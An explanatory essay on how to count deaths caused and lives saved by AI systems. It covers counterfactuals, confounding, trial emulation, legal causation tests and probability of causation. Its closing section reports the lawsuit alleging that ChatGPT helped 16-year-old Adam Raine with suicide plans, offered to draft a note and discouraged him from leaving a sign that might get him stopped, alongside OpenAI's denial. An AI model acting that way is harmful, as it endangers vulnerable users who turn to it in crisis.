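# Counting the deaths AI causes and the lives it saves

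## What a count of deaths or lives saved claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now involved in many situations where someone could die. Hospitals run software that warns staff when a patient is about to get worse, some cars drive themselves, and people in distress talk to chatbots. Regulators, journalists and AI companies want to know how many people died because such a system was in use, and how many are alive because of it. Existing figures come from two different activities, collecting reports of deaths and calculating how many deaths did not happen.

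The website LLMDeathCount collects reports of people who died after conversations with a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text. According to *LLM deaths reach 23* (2026), a news item on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the list had 23 deaths in March 2026 and went back three years. Most were suicides, and 16 involved OpenAI's ChatGPT. A newsroom count in Futurism's *Quadruple It* found nine publicly reported deaths linked to ChatGPT. A death enters such a total only if somebody notices it, connects it with a chatbot and publishes the connection.

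Figures for lives saved are calculated. The American health group Kaiser Permanente credits an early-warning system in 21 of its Californian hospitals with saving 520 lives a year, though nobody can identify the 520 patients. Researchers compared 15,487 patients who reached the system's alert threshold with 28,462 who would have triggered an alert had the system been active. Mortality was 16 percent lower among the patients with the system, Kaiser Permanente (2020) reported. Other figures have much less evidence behind them. The Washington Times (2023) repeated an estimate by the author Pascal Bornet that "intelligent automation" could prevent 6 to 18 million early deaths a year, which is simply 10 to 30 percent of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths.

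Subtracting the 23 deaths from the 520 lives saved gives 497, but that figure is meaningless as a net count of lives saved by AI. The 23 deaths happened over three years among chatbot users, while the 520 is a yearly figure for hospital patients in one region. Even if the periods and populations matched, the subtraction would be invalid. The 23 is a gross count, which neither excludes people who would have died anyway nor subtracts anyone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, whereas the 520 is already the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the alert system. If an alert led to a fatal treatment, that death raised mortality among patients with the system and so already lowered the 520.

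Three quantities get mixed up in these counts. An *implicated death* is one in which someone reports that an AI system played a part, whether or not it made the difference. LLMDeathCount's 23 are implicated deaths, even though MEXC writes of deaths "caused" by language models. An *attributable death* is one that would not have occurred when it did if the system had been absent or replaced by a named alternative. The *net effect* is deaths prevented minus deaths caused, for a given population, period and alternative. Kaiser Permanente's 520 is an estimate of a net effect.

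### The outcome nobody sees

Attributable deaths and net effects both depend on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the AI system, or with the named alternative. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives the standard definition. A person has one outcome under each of two conditions, such as using a chatbot and not using it. The chatbot had an effect on that person if and only if the two outcomes differ.

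A person lives through only one of the conditions, so no one can ever observe the other outcome. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* notes that statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Höfler allows an exception for cases with strong physical evidence, such as a bullet in a body that investigators can match to a gun. Even then, the victim might have died of heart failure at the moment of the shot, though an autopsy can check for that. A chat transcript is weaker evidence than a bullet because it records what the user read but not what the user would have done without reading it.

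Under this definition, whether an AI caused a death also depends on what it is compared with. In 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the Washington Times's account of the federal investigation, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver spent most of the last six seconds looking down. The death is plausibly attributable to the system if the alternative is an attentive driver in an ordinary car, but it may not be if the alternative is the same driver looking at the same phone in an ordinary car (though she might have watched the road if she had been steering). The AI need not be the only cause, because Höfler defines a cause as a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred, and one death can have several.

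Effects are easier to estimate for a group than for one person, because other people's outcomes can be used in place of the missing ones. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* states that this gives the right answer if those outcomes match the ones the exposed people would have had without the system. Höfler calls this exchangeability, meaning that if the two groups had swapped places, each would have had the other's outcomes. Assigning people to the system at random is the surest way to get close to it.

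Most AI use involves no such assignment, and Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that the substitutes are poor. Most knowledge of AI use comes from the platforms' own logs, which cover only active users. The paper compares this to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. People unexposed to AI are also hard to find, since someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an algorithm setting their place in an emergency-room queue.

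### Twelve deaths against an expected ten

In an invented example with good data, 100,000 people use a chatbot for a year and 12 of them die of a particular cause. Among comparable people who do not use it, the *base rate* of such deaths is 10 per 100,000 a year, so the expected number among the users is 10.

The *risk* is the share of people who die within the period, here 12 in 100,000, or 0.012 percent. A *rate* divides deaths by the time people spent exposed. If all the users used the chatbot for the full year, the rate is 12 per 100,000 person-years. If they used it for six months on average, the same 12 deaths came from 50,000 person-years, so the rate is 24 per 100,000 person-years and the expected number of deaths drops to 5. Confusing risk with rate can therefore hide a doubling of the death rate or make one appear where there is none.

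Subtracting 10 from 12 gives the *risk difference*, 2 extra deaths per 100,000 users, and dividing 12 by 10 gives the *risk ratio*, 1.2. A headline could correctly report either "20 percent more deaths" or "two more deaths in a hundred thousand", but calculating the number of deaths requires the risk difference.

A count of 12 deaths in a year when 10 were expected may be due to chance. If each death is an independent event and the long-run average is 10 a year, the probability of exactly *k* deaths in a year is given by the Poisson formula, e^(−10) × 10^*k* / *k*!. Adding up the terms from 12 onward gives about 0.30, so even if a chatbot had no effect, there would be 12 or more deaths in about three years out of ten. There would be 8 or fewer in about one year out of three, which the chatbot's maker could report as a reduction of 20 percent or more. The lowest count that chance alone would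 reach or exceed less than one year in twenty is 16.

A *confidence interval* expresses the same uncertainty as the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, given the method's assumptions. By the usual 95 percent standard, a count of 12 is compatible with a true average from about 6.2 to 21. Dividing by the expected 10 gives a risk ratio between 0.62 and 2.1, which corresponds to anything from about 4 deaths prevented to 11 caused. With a hundred times as many users, and 1,200 deaths against an expected 1,000, the interval for the ratio narrows to roughly 1.13 to 1.27, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the excess.

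A larger sample does not remove *confounding*, a difference between exposed and unexposed people that itself changes the outcome and so can be mistaken for an effect of the exposure. Suppose the expected 10 came from the general population, where 10 percent of people have a depressive illness that multiplies the risk of this death by five. If 17 percent of the chatbot's users have the illness, the expected number for people like them is 12, which accounts for the whole excess without any effect from the chatbot. Parikh and colleagues raise a version of this worry, that adolescents prone to depression may be the ones who seek out a chatbot's support. The interval of 1.13 to 1.27 would be just as narrow with this error, because its width reflects only chance.

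### An excess has no names

Even if the excess of 2 deaths is real, and not due to chance or confounding, the data can't show which two of the twelve people the chatbot killed. People who count the victims of disasters have long had the same difficulty.

After Hurricane María struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official death toll stayed at 64 for many months. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, used monthly deaths from 2010 to 2016 to predict the deaths of 2017, and then subtracted the prediction from what happened. September and October came out 910 deaths above it, with a 95 percent uncertainty interval of 440 to 1,390. They ran the same calculation on the months before the storm as a check and found no gap of that size. (An earlier estimate by another team, which had to rely on a household survey, was 4,645, with an interval from 793 to 8,498.)

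Spagat and van Weezel say the figure of 910 can't provide a full list of the hurricane's victims. They call plans for such a list misguided because too many cases would be ambiguous. For example, a man might have a heart attack while ambulance drivers are scarce and die before he reaches a hospital. An ambulance might have saved him, or he might have died even in the best of circumstances.

A further problem is that the chatbot may have killed more than two people and saved some others. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) distinguishes the finding that more people die on average with a treatment than without it from the finding that the treatment "kills" some people who would have lived untreated. A randomised trial can establish the average, but as *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) explains, it gives the outcomes under each option separately and never shows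 what the same person's outcome would be under both.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the limits that the data place on the number of people harmed. That number is at least the excess and at most the number of people who had the bad outcome. If the 12 and the 10 are exact, the chatbot killed at least 2 people and at most 12. Every row below fits the same data.

| Killed by the chatbot | Saved by it | Would have died that year either way |
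|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 |

Kallus shows that dividing people by known characteristics can narrow the range. If users under 25 had 9 deaths against an expected 3, and older users had 3 against an expected 7, the totals would still be 12 deaths against an expected 10. But we would know that the chatbot killed at least 6 of the younger users and saved at least 4 of the older ones.

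The same reasoning applies when the difference is zero. If 10 users had died and 10 deaths were expected, the chatbot might have affected nobody, or it might have killed 10 people and saved 10 others. Kallus writes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" How likely the extreme rows are depends on what the system does to people and can't be calculated from these totals alone.

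Timing is another reason an excess can differ from the number of attributable deaths. If the system causes someone to die in March who would otherwise have died that October, the yearly excess does not change, because the person dies within the year either way. The death is still attributable, since it would not have occurred when it did without the system. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* sets out the distinction that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins drew between *excess cases*, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, and *etiologic cases*, which the exposure caused at the time they occurred. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but an etiologic case need not be an excess case. Standard methods therefore generally understate the share of cases that an exposure caused, by an unknown amount, as *Causal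 models in epidemiology* notes. Some of the people in the table's right-hand column may belong among the attributable deaths.

### Who does the counting

Most reports of implicated deaths come from incident databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which relies on public media reports and so probably misses many events, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* but warns against reporting its contents as the organisation's official view. Newsrooms such as Futurism also keep tallies. Companies tend to publish figures for lives saved or crashes avoided, often from research by their own staff. Outside researchers also estimate effects, and public investigators examine single events, such as Herzberg's death.

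No official register of deaths attributable to AI appears to exist as of December 2026. An undated Milwaukee Independent article found no government agency, international watchdog or industry group with a public database of them. The founder of a private index who sought funding through Manifund's *deathbench.com* knew of no well-maintained repository either. More generally, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that nobody had yet implemented AI incident reporting on a wide scale.

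Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposed United States register that would require companies to report deaths. The register would record implicated deaths, but someone would still have to work out the expected number. In June 2026 the founder of the AI Incident Database was still advising governments on where to begin, and suggested starting with security incidents (McGregor 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

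## Stating the question before counting

Nobody can answer "does AI kill people?" with a number, because the question doesn't specify which AI, which people or what would have happened to them otherwise. An answerable question has to be more specific. One example concerns DeepCARS, a South Korean program that estimates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Among adults on the general wards of one hospital in 2023, how many more or fewer die within 30 days of first reaching a risk score of 95 if staff see alerts from DeepCARS version 1.3.2 than if they see only a conventional early-warning score?

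The longer question specifies the system and its version, the exposed population, the comparator, the outcome and the follow-up time. The version includes the settings, since each hospital can choose its own alert threshold for DeepCARS. The choice of population affects how large a benefit looks. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepCARS for a year at a Korean university hospital, where 2,906 of 35,627 admissions set off an alert. If the program had prevented ten deaths, that would be 3.4 per 1,000 admissions with an alert but 0.3 per 1,000 admissions overall.

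Some epidemiologists think this demands too much precision. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that obesity has no single well-defined effect on mortality, because exercise and liposuction both make people thinner but may change their risk of death differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that on this view nobody could say that 100,000 deaths a year are attributable to obesity, and that epidemiologists would end up studying only interventions. The objection is somewhat persuasive if the question is whether chatbots can contribute to suicide at all, but much less so if the question is how many deaths they cause, because removing chatbots altogether, going back to last year's version and barring under-18s would probably each prevent a different number.

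### A template for incident counts

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers people who monitor AI incidents a template called SORT. The letters stand for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. A SORT question has the form "among these subjects that have this opportunity, how many risk events occur per timeframe?" For example, among US teenagers who use companion chatbots, how many die by suicide per calendar year? The subject can also be a system or, as in the paper's case study on self-harm, a conversation.

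An incident in a database may match the whole question or only part of it. An adult's suicide fits the example except for the subject, and a teenager's suicide attempt fits except for the risk event. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the question may be too narrow if partial matches far outnumber full ones. The analyst can then widen it openly, which is better than counting partial matches without saying so.

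SORT is modelled on PICO, a formula from medicine that stands for patient, intervention, comparison and outcome, but it leaves out the comparison. The answer to a SORT question is a count or rate of what happened, like the 12 deaths in the earlier invented example, and it does not show how many of those deaths are attributable to the system. Mengesha and colleagues do say that a full analysis must subtract any harm that the AI avoids by displacing other causes of harm. To allow for that subtraction, the question needs a further clause, beginning "than if", that states the comparison.

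### The trial nobody ran

A randomised trial is the most direct way to answer a "than if" question. Where a trial isn't feasible, researchers can write the protocol of the trial they would have run and imitate it with existing records, a method known as *target trial emulation*. Suppose a hospital group switched on an alert program at some of its hospitals six months before the others. The trial protocol and its emulation might look like this.

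| Part of the protocol | In the trial | In existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults on general wards who reach the alert threshold for the first time | The same, with scores recomputed from stored vital signs |
| Treatment | Staff see the program's alerts, or only the conventional score | Hospitals with the program on, or with it not yet on |
| Assignment | At random | By hospital and date, with adjustment for age, diagnosis and severity |
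| Start of follow-up | Moment of assignment | Moment the score first reaches the threshold, in both groups |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days | Death within 30 days, from the national death register |

In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues ask researchers to describe each treatment in enough detail for someone else to carry it out. That includes "usual care", which could mean a nurse's judgement at one hospital and an automated score at another. Researchers also have to say whether they are estimating the effect of switching the program on, whatever staff then do, or the effect if staff follow the protocol and act on every alert. If everyone ignored a good program, the first effect would be small, but the second might still be large.

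If somebody has already run a similar trial, *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* recommends using that trial as a guide to the protocol.

Emulation does not remove confounding. The hospitals that got the program first may already have been better run, and adjusting for patients' ages won't correct for that. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, warn in particular of confounding by indication, which arises when doctors choose a treatment because of how ill the patient is. A careful protocol can, however, prevent errors that researchers introduce themselves, mostly by starting follow-up at the wrong time.

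### Immortal time

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study comparing lung-cancer surgery within six months of diagnosis with no surgery. If the researchers use later records to put everyone who had the operation in the surgery group, a patient who died in the second month while waiting for it counts as a death without surgery. So nobody in the surgery group can have died before the operation. This wait is called *immortal time*, and it makes surgery look better than it is.

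The error can be large. An analysis of one chemotherapy treatment for ovarian cancer that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that the outcome occurred at little more than half the rate among treated patients. An analysis that imitated a trial showed no such benefit, with a hazard ratio of 1.12 and a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.28.

The DeepCARS study appears to have the same problem. Of the 2,906 alerted admissions, Park and colleagues counted the 1,409 in which staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours as AI-guided and the other 1,497 as usual care. In-hospital mortality was 1.70 percent in the AI-guided group and 2.74 percent in the usual-care group, or about 24 deaths against 41. But a patient who died three hours after the alert, before anyone had responded, was automatically counted as usual care. If eight of the 41 died like that and would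 have had a response within the day had they lived, moving them to the AI-guided group would make the two death rates practically equal. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and condition at admission, but that doesn't put any of these deaths in the right group.

The comparison group is also a problem. The alerts were running for both groups, so the study compares patients who got a response with patients who didn't, and staff might have responded to some of these patients without any AI.

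One remedy is to compare everyone who reaches the threshold while the program is on with everyone who would have reached it while the program is off, whatever staff do afterwards. The Kaiser Permanente comparison did this. Hansford and colleagues describe another remedy for when the question is about responding within 24 hours. The analyst makes two copies of each patient's record and assigns one to "response within 24 hours" and the other to "no response". Each copy leaves the analysis when the patient's actual care departs from the assigned strategy, and the analyst gives extra weight to similar patients who remain. A patient who dies at hour three without a response counts as a death under both strategies, because the care up to that point was compatible with either.

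Follow-up can also start too late. A study that begins in 2026 with people who have used a companion chatbot since 2024 leaves out every user who died in between, so it could find the chatbot safe partly because the most vulnerable users are already missing. In the classic case, an observational study found less heart disease among women already taking hormone therapy than among women who were not, but a later randomised trial found more among women who started it. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data by comparing women who started the therapy with women who didn't, they also found an increased risk. To avoid this problem, researchers usually include only new users, which for chatbots would require knowing when each person began.

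These are common mistakes even in drug research, where the methods are much older than in AI research. Hansford and colleagues report that over 75 percent of 200 observational drug studies had at least one avoidable bias of this kind. (For what seems to be the same sample, Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, put the figure at 70 percent.)

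### People who never open a chatbot

Researchers can compare people who take a new drug with people who don't, but AI can affect even people who don't use it. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. *Personal exposure* is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. *Ambient exposure* comes from algorithms that other people and institutions run, such as those that rank search results, decide insurance claims or set the emergency-room queue mentioned earlier.

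Ambient exposure to AI limits what a comparison between users and non-users can show. If the same algorithm sets the queue for both groups, it affects both death rates, and its effect mostly cancels out. The comparison may still estimate the effect of adding a companion chatbot to a life that already contains other AI. "No companion chatbot, everything else unchanged" is a usable comparator, but "no AI" is not, because almost nobody lives without AI.

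Standard methods also assume that one person's exposure doesn't change another person's outcome. Parikh and colleagues point out that a feed which learns from collective behaviour breaks this assumption, because one person's actions change what others see. A hospital alert could break it too, by drawing nurses away from other patients. Suppose an alert program would flag 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. Without the program, 50 of those 1,000 and 45 of the other 9,000 would die. With it, 40 and 51 would die. A study of only the flagged patients would find ten fewer deaths, but the hospital as a whole would have only four fewer. Randomising whole hospitals or wards, and counting deaths among all their patients, would capture both the benefit to flagged patients and the harm to others.

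The other assumption is that everyone in the exposed group gets the same treatment. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two teenagers who each use it for an hour a day may have quite different experiences. The company also updates the model. Parikh and colleagues sketch a 12-month study of 13- to 17-year-olds without a diagnosis of depression, which would measure chatbot use from app logs and the teenagers' own reports. They list changes to the chatbot between measurements as one of the difficulties. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) has since used target trial emulation on a related question in adults.

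"Access to this app, as the company ran it from January to June 2026" is a definite exposure even though no two users had the same conversations, and a study can estimate its average effect. The estimate may not hold for the July version. Updates can help researchers, because when a company changes its safety filters on a known date, they can compare outcomes before and after the change.

### Deaths and years of life

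Studies of medical AI count deaths over different periods. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of AI-read electrocardiograms that counted deaths within 90 days, and *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes a pneumonia study that used 30 days. Park and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, which can fall just because patients go home to die. The period matters because every prevented death is a postponed one. A tool that delays a death from day 25 to day 35 gives the patient ten more days, which counts as a prevented death at 30 days but not at 90.

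*Life-years* measure how long a death is postponed. *Quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs, multiply each year by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. In this invented comparison, two tools prevent the same number of deaths in a year.

| | Ward alerts, patients around 80 with heart failure | Collision avoidance, drivers around 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 100 | 100 |
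| Average years gained per person | 1.5 | 55 |
| Life-years gained | 150 | 5,500 |
| Average health weight | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| QALYs gained | 90 | 4,950 |

The collision system gains about 37 times as many life-years and 55 times as many QALYs. Economists often discount future years. At 3 percent a year, the 55 years count as about 27, which roughly halves the gap in life-years but leaves it very large.

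Both measures need an estimate of how long the survivors will live, which is easy to get wrong. An average 80-year-old might expect to live eight or nine more years, so using a general life table for the heart-failure patients would multiply their estimated gain by more than five. Many people also object to QALYs on moral grounds, because a year of life for someone with a lasting disability counts for less than a year for someone without one. Deaths can still be a reasonable outcome to count, but "100 lives saved" describes both columns of the table, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which one it refers to.

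### Compared with what

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a three-week trial in which people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot and people who used ChatGPT both had fewer depressive symptoms than people who got nothing. The chatbots might have looked less effective against weekly sessions with a therapist, but the trial had no such group. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites retrospective studies of emergency departments in which human triage did better than AI triage on outcomes including mortality.

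Suppose that among 10,000 hospital patients, 100 die within 30 days when staff use an AI alert. Of the same patients, 120 would have died with no warning tool, 102 with ordinary early-warning software, and 90 with a well-staffed team of nurses checking patients around the clock. The AI therefore prevents 20 deaths, prevents two or causes ten, depending on which alternative it is compared with. A company that wants an impressive figure will be tempted to compare it with no warning tool. A stricter test of cardiac-arrest alerts is in preparation. The trial protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* compares AI with usual care that includes conventional early-warning scores. Disputes over driverless cars involve a similar choice, between comparing them with the average human driver and with a sober, attentive one.

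The right comparison depends on what the number is for. If the hospital bought the program to replace its night team, patients would otherwise have had that team, and the replacement caused the ten extra deaths. If the hospital never had such a team and couldn't have hired one, the program didn't cause those ten deaths. Comparing the program with the nurses is still useful for deciding what the hospital should pay for next.

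## Judging whether AI caused a particular death

Editors of the AI Incident Database have to decide whether AI contributed enough to a death to list it. They use a version of the *but-for test* from law, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave an event out if the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. For instance, a leak of employee data from a company's AI program doesn't qualify if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component caused the leak.

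An AI system that passes the test is "implicated", which in practice means that if the published account is right, the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without AI. The system need not be the only cause or the main one. Atherton and McGregor warn that the word does not mean the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. It also doesn't mean that anyone has established causation. Editors apply the test to what published sources allege and don't investigate every allegation themselves.

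Because of the words "in the same way", the database can include some deaths that are not attributable to AI. Suppose a driverless ambulance crashes and kills a patient whose ruptured artery would have killed him in the same minute. The death qualifies for the database because, without the AI, he would have died of the rupture instead of the crash. But it isn't attributable to AI, because he would have died at the same time anyway.

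### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a patient receives two overdoses at the same moment, one because of an AI dosing program's error and the other because of a nurse's, and either alone would have killed her. Preventing only one error would not have saved her, so by the but-for test neither error caused her death, although she plainly died of an overdose.

The test also works poorly when one cause acts just before another that would have had the same result. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and a lorry with failed brakes would have hit her two seconds later. She would have died without the car, so the test implies that the car didn't cause her death. One reply is that she wouldn't have died at that exact moment, but if a two-second difference is enough, a navigation app that sends a dying man's ambulance down a slightly slower road may also count as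 a cause of his death.

The same choice arises when AI only hastens a death. For example, a man with terminal cancer might die three weeks sooner because a triage program ranked him low. His death is attributable to the AI, but the record should include an estimate of the time he lost.

Deaths are harder to judge when the AI failed to act. A hospital's sepsis alarm stays silent, for example, and a patient dies. She might have lived if the alarm had sounded, but she would also have had no warning on a ward without an alarm. Atherton and McGregor list failed detections among the ways a system can be implicated, so their editors would presumably imagine the alarm sounding. Whether the death is attributable depends on the comparator. Compared with a ward that has no alarm, the silent alarm made no difference, unless the nurses had stopped doing their own checks because they trusted it.

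### Repairs from philosophy and law

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual causation* in 2005, which Halpern simplified in 2015. An analyst first writes down how each event depends on the others. The analyst then checks whether removing the suspected cause would change the outcome while some of the other facts stay as they really were. For the pedestrian, let T mean that the lorry is coming, C that the car hits her, L that the lorry hits her and D that she dies:

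L = T and not C

D = C or L

The car hit her and the lorry did not, so L is false. If we remove the car and let everything else follow, L becomes true and she dies. If we remove the car but hold L at its actual value, she lives, which makes the car an actual cause. Removing only one of the two overdoses never saves the patient, but removing both does. On Halpern's version, the two overdoses together are the cause, and each is part of it.

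Lawyers have another way to handle double causes. Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The program's overdose and the lack of an antidote were together enough to kill the patient, and the lack of an antidote would not have been enough without the overdose. So the program's error was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the nurse's.

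American courts have often used a looser test, the *substantial factor*. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have done the same damage. California's standard jury instructions still define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. This definition is easy to explain to a jury, but it leaves open how large a contribution must be to count as substantial. An optional sentence in the instructions restores the but-for test by excluding conduct without which the same harm would have occurred.

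These repairs help assign responsibility, but they don't establish that a death would have been avoided without the AI, as a count of lives requires. Removing the dosing program alone would not have saved the patient with two overdoses, so her death should not be included in that count. The repairs also require knowing how the causes work. An investigator can learn from pharmacology what dose is enough to kill, but nobody can list a set of conditions sufficient for suicide.

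### Grading cases like drug reactions

Drug-safety staff have long judged reports of individual patients who became ill after taking a medicine. Many use the WHO-UMC system, a set of grades from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Its four main grades, slightly simplified, are these.

| Grade | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug | After taking it again |
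|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the reaction | Patient improves as expected | Reaction returns, if a test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Patient improves as expected | No test needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the reaction | Unknown or unclear | No test needed |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | No requirement | No requirement |

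Two further grades cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

The *Naranjo scale*, from 1981, turns similar criteria into ten questions with points. A reaction that began after the patient took the drug scores 2, and one that began earlier scores −1. Improvement after stopping the drug adds 1 point, and a return of the reaction on re-exposure adds 2. The score falls by 1 if other causes could have produced the reaction on their own, and rises by 2 if the assessor has ruled them out. The remaining questions cover topics such as dose, earlier reports and objective confirmation. A total of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

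A patient who has died can't improve after stopping the drug, react to it again, or be given a placebo, which rules out 4 of the 13 possible points on this scale. Another point is for a toxic concentration of the drug in the blood, which has no equivalent for a chatbot. A death linked to a chatbot can therefore score at most 8, which is too low to be rated "definite".

Of the remaining criteria, the search for alternative explanations applies best to AI. Timing also applies, but it is weak evidence when someone uses a product every day, because they will have used it shortly before almost anything that happens to them. Hours of use can stand in for dose. Withdrawal is informative only when the person survives, for example if a user's delusions fade after he stops talking to a chatbot.

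As a partial substitute for re-exposing the person, investigators can run a car's saved sensor data, or a saved conversation, through the same version of the software and see whether it produces the same output. This shows whether the output was a fluke, but not what the person would have done if the output had been different.

To judge whether AI caused a death, investigators need records that the public rarely sees. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an incident can result from a chain of causes, including flaws in training, misleading inputs and errors in how the system interpreted its task. So that investigators can tell these causes apart, the paper recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the system used, and hand them over on request. Existing AI incident databases usually lack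 these records because they depend on voluntary and mostly public information.

### From a risk ratio to one person

Where researchers have measured an effect across a population, they can work out a probability for a single case. Suppose each of N exposed people has a risk *r*₁ of dying within the year, and would have had a risk *r*₀ without the exposure. Then N × *r*₁ of them die, and N × *r*₀ would have died in any case. If an investigator picks one of the dead at random, the chance that the exposure made the difference is the excess divided by all the deaths, or (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁. Dividing top and bottom by *r*₀ gives the usual formula for the *probability of causation*, where RR is the risk ratio:

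(RR − 1)/RR

With 12 deaths against an expected 10, the risk ratio is 1.2 and the probability that AI caused a particular death is 0.2/1.2, or 17 percent, the same as 2 excess deaths out of 12. At a risk ratio of 2, the probability is 50 percent. Civil courts generally require a claim to be "more likely than not", so some American courts have looked for a risk ratio above 2 in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

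The probability is as uncertain as the risk ratio used to calculate it. For those 12 deaths, the interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.62 to 2.1, so the probability could be anything from zero to 52 percent. The probability also depends on which group the person belongs to. If users under 25 have 9 deaths against an expected 3, their risk ratio is 3, and the probability for a 19-year-old user is 67 percent.

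Greenland and Robins object that the formula can understate the probability because it counts only people who would otherwise have survived the year. Suppose the chatbot also hastened the deaths of four of the ten people who would have died by December anyway. It then caused 6 of the 12 deaths, so the probability that it caused a particular one is 50 percent. Comparing year-end totals can't reveal those four deaths, so a court that insists on a risk ratio of 2 may reject claims that are more likely than not to be true. Greenland called this practice "a methodologic error that has become a social problem" in the subtitle of a 1999 paper.

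In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how far data can narrow the probability that a person who was exposed and died would have lived without the exposure. Without confounding, this probability is at least (RR − 1)/RR. It is at most the share of unexposed people who survive divided by the share of exposed people who die, capped at 100 percent. When deaths are rare, the upper limit is always 100 percent, so the range for the 12 deaths is 17 to 100 percent. The lower limit is exact only if the chatbot never saves anyone. If it killed seven people and saved five, the probability would be 7/12, or 58 percent.

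Combining a trial with records of what people choose can greatly narrow the range. In Tian and Pearl's invented example, 16 in 1,000 people die in a trial if they get a drug and 14 in 1,000 if they don't. The risk ratio is about 1.14, so the simple formula gives 12.5 percent. Outside the trial, 1,000 people choose the drug and 2 of them die, while 1,000 avoid it and 28 die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The people who avoided the drug already account for all 28, so nobody who chose it would have died without it. Apart from sampling error, the probability that the drug killed the two who took it and died is therefore 100 percent.

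For chatbots and suicide, this would require both a trial large enough to count deaths and records of who uses which chatbots. The existing population evidence is much weaker, and for most individual deaths an investigator has only the facts of the case.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. An article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025) describes both sides' accounts.

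The family says that by March he was spending about four hours a day with ChatGPT and treated it as his closest confidant. He had attempted suicide several times while using it. According to the lawsuit, it gave him information that could help his plans and offered to help write a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so somebody would find it and try to stop him, it advised him not to.

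OpenAI calls the death a tragedy but denies responsibility. It says that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke terms forbidding its use for self-harm, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It also says the lawsuit quotes selectively from the chats, and it has given the court full transcripts under seal.

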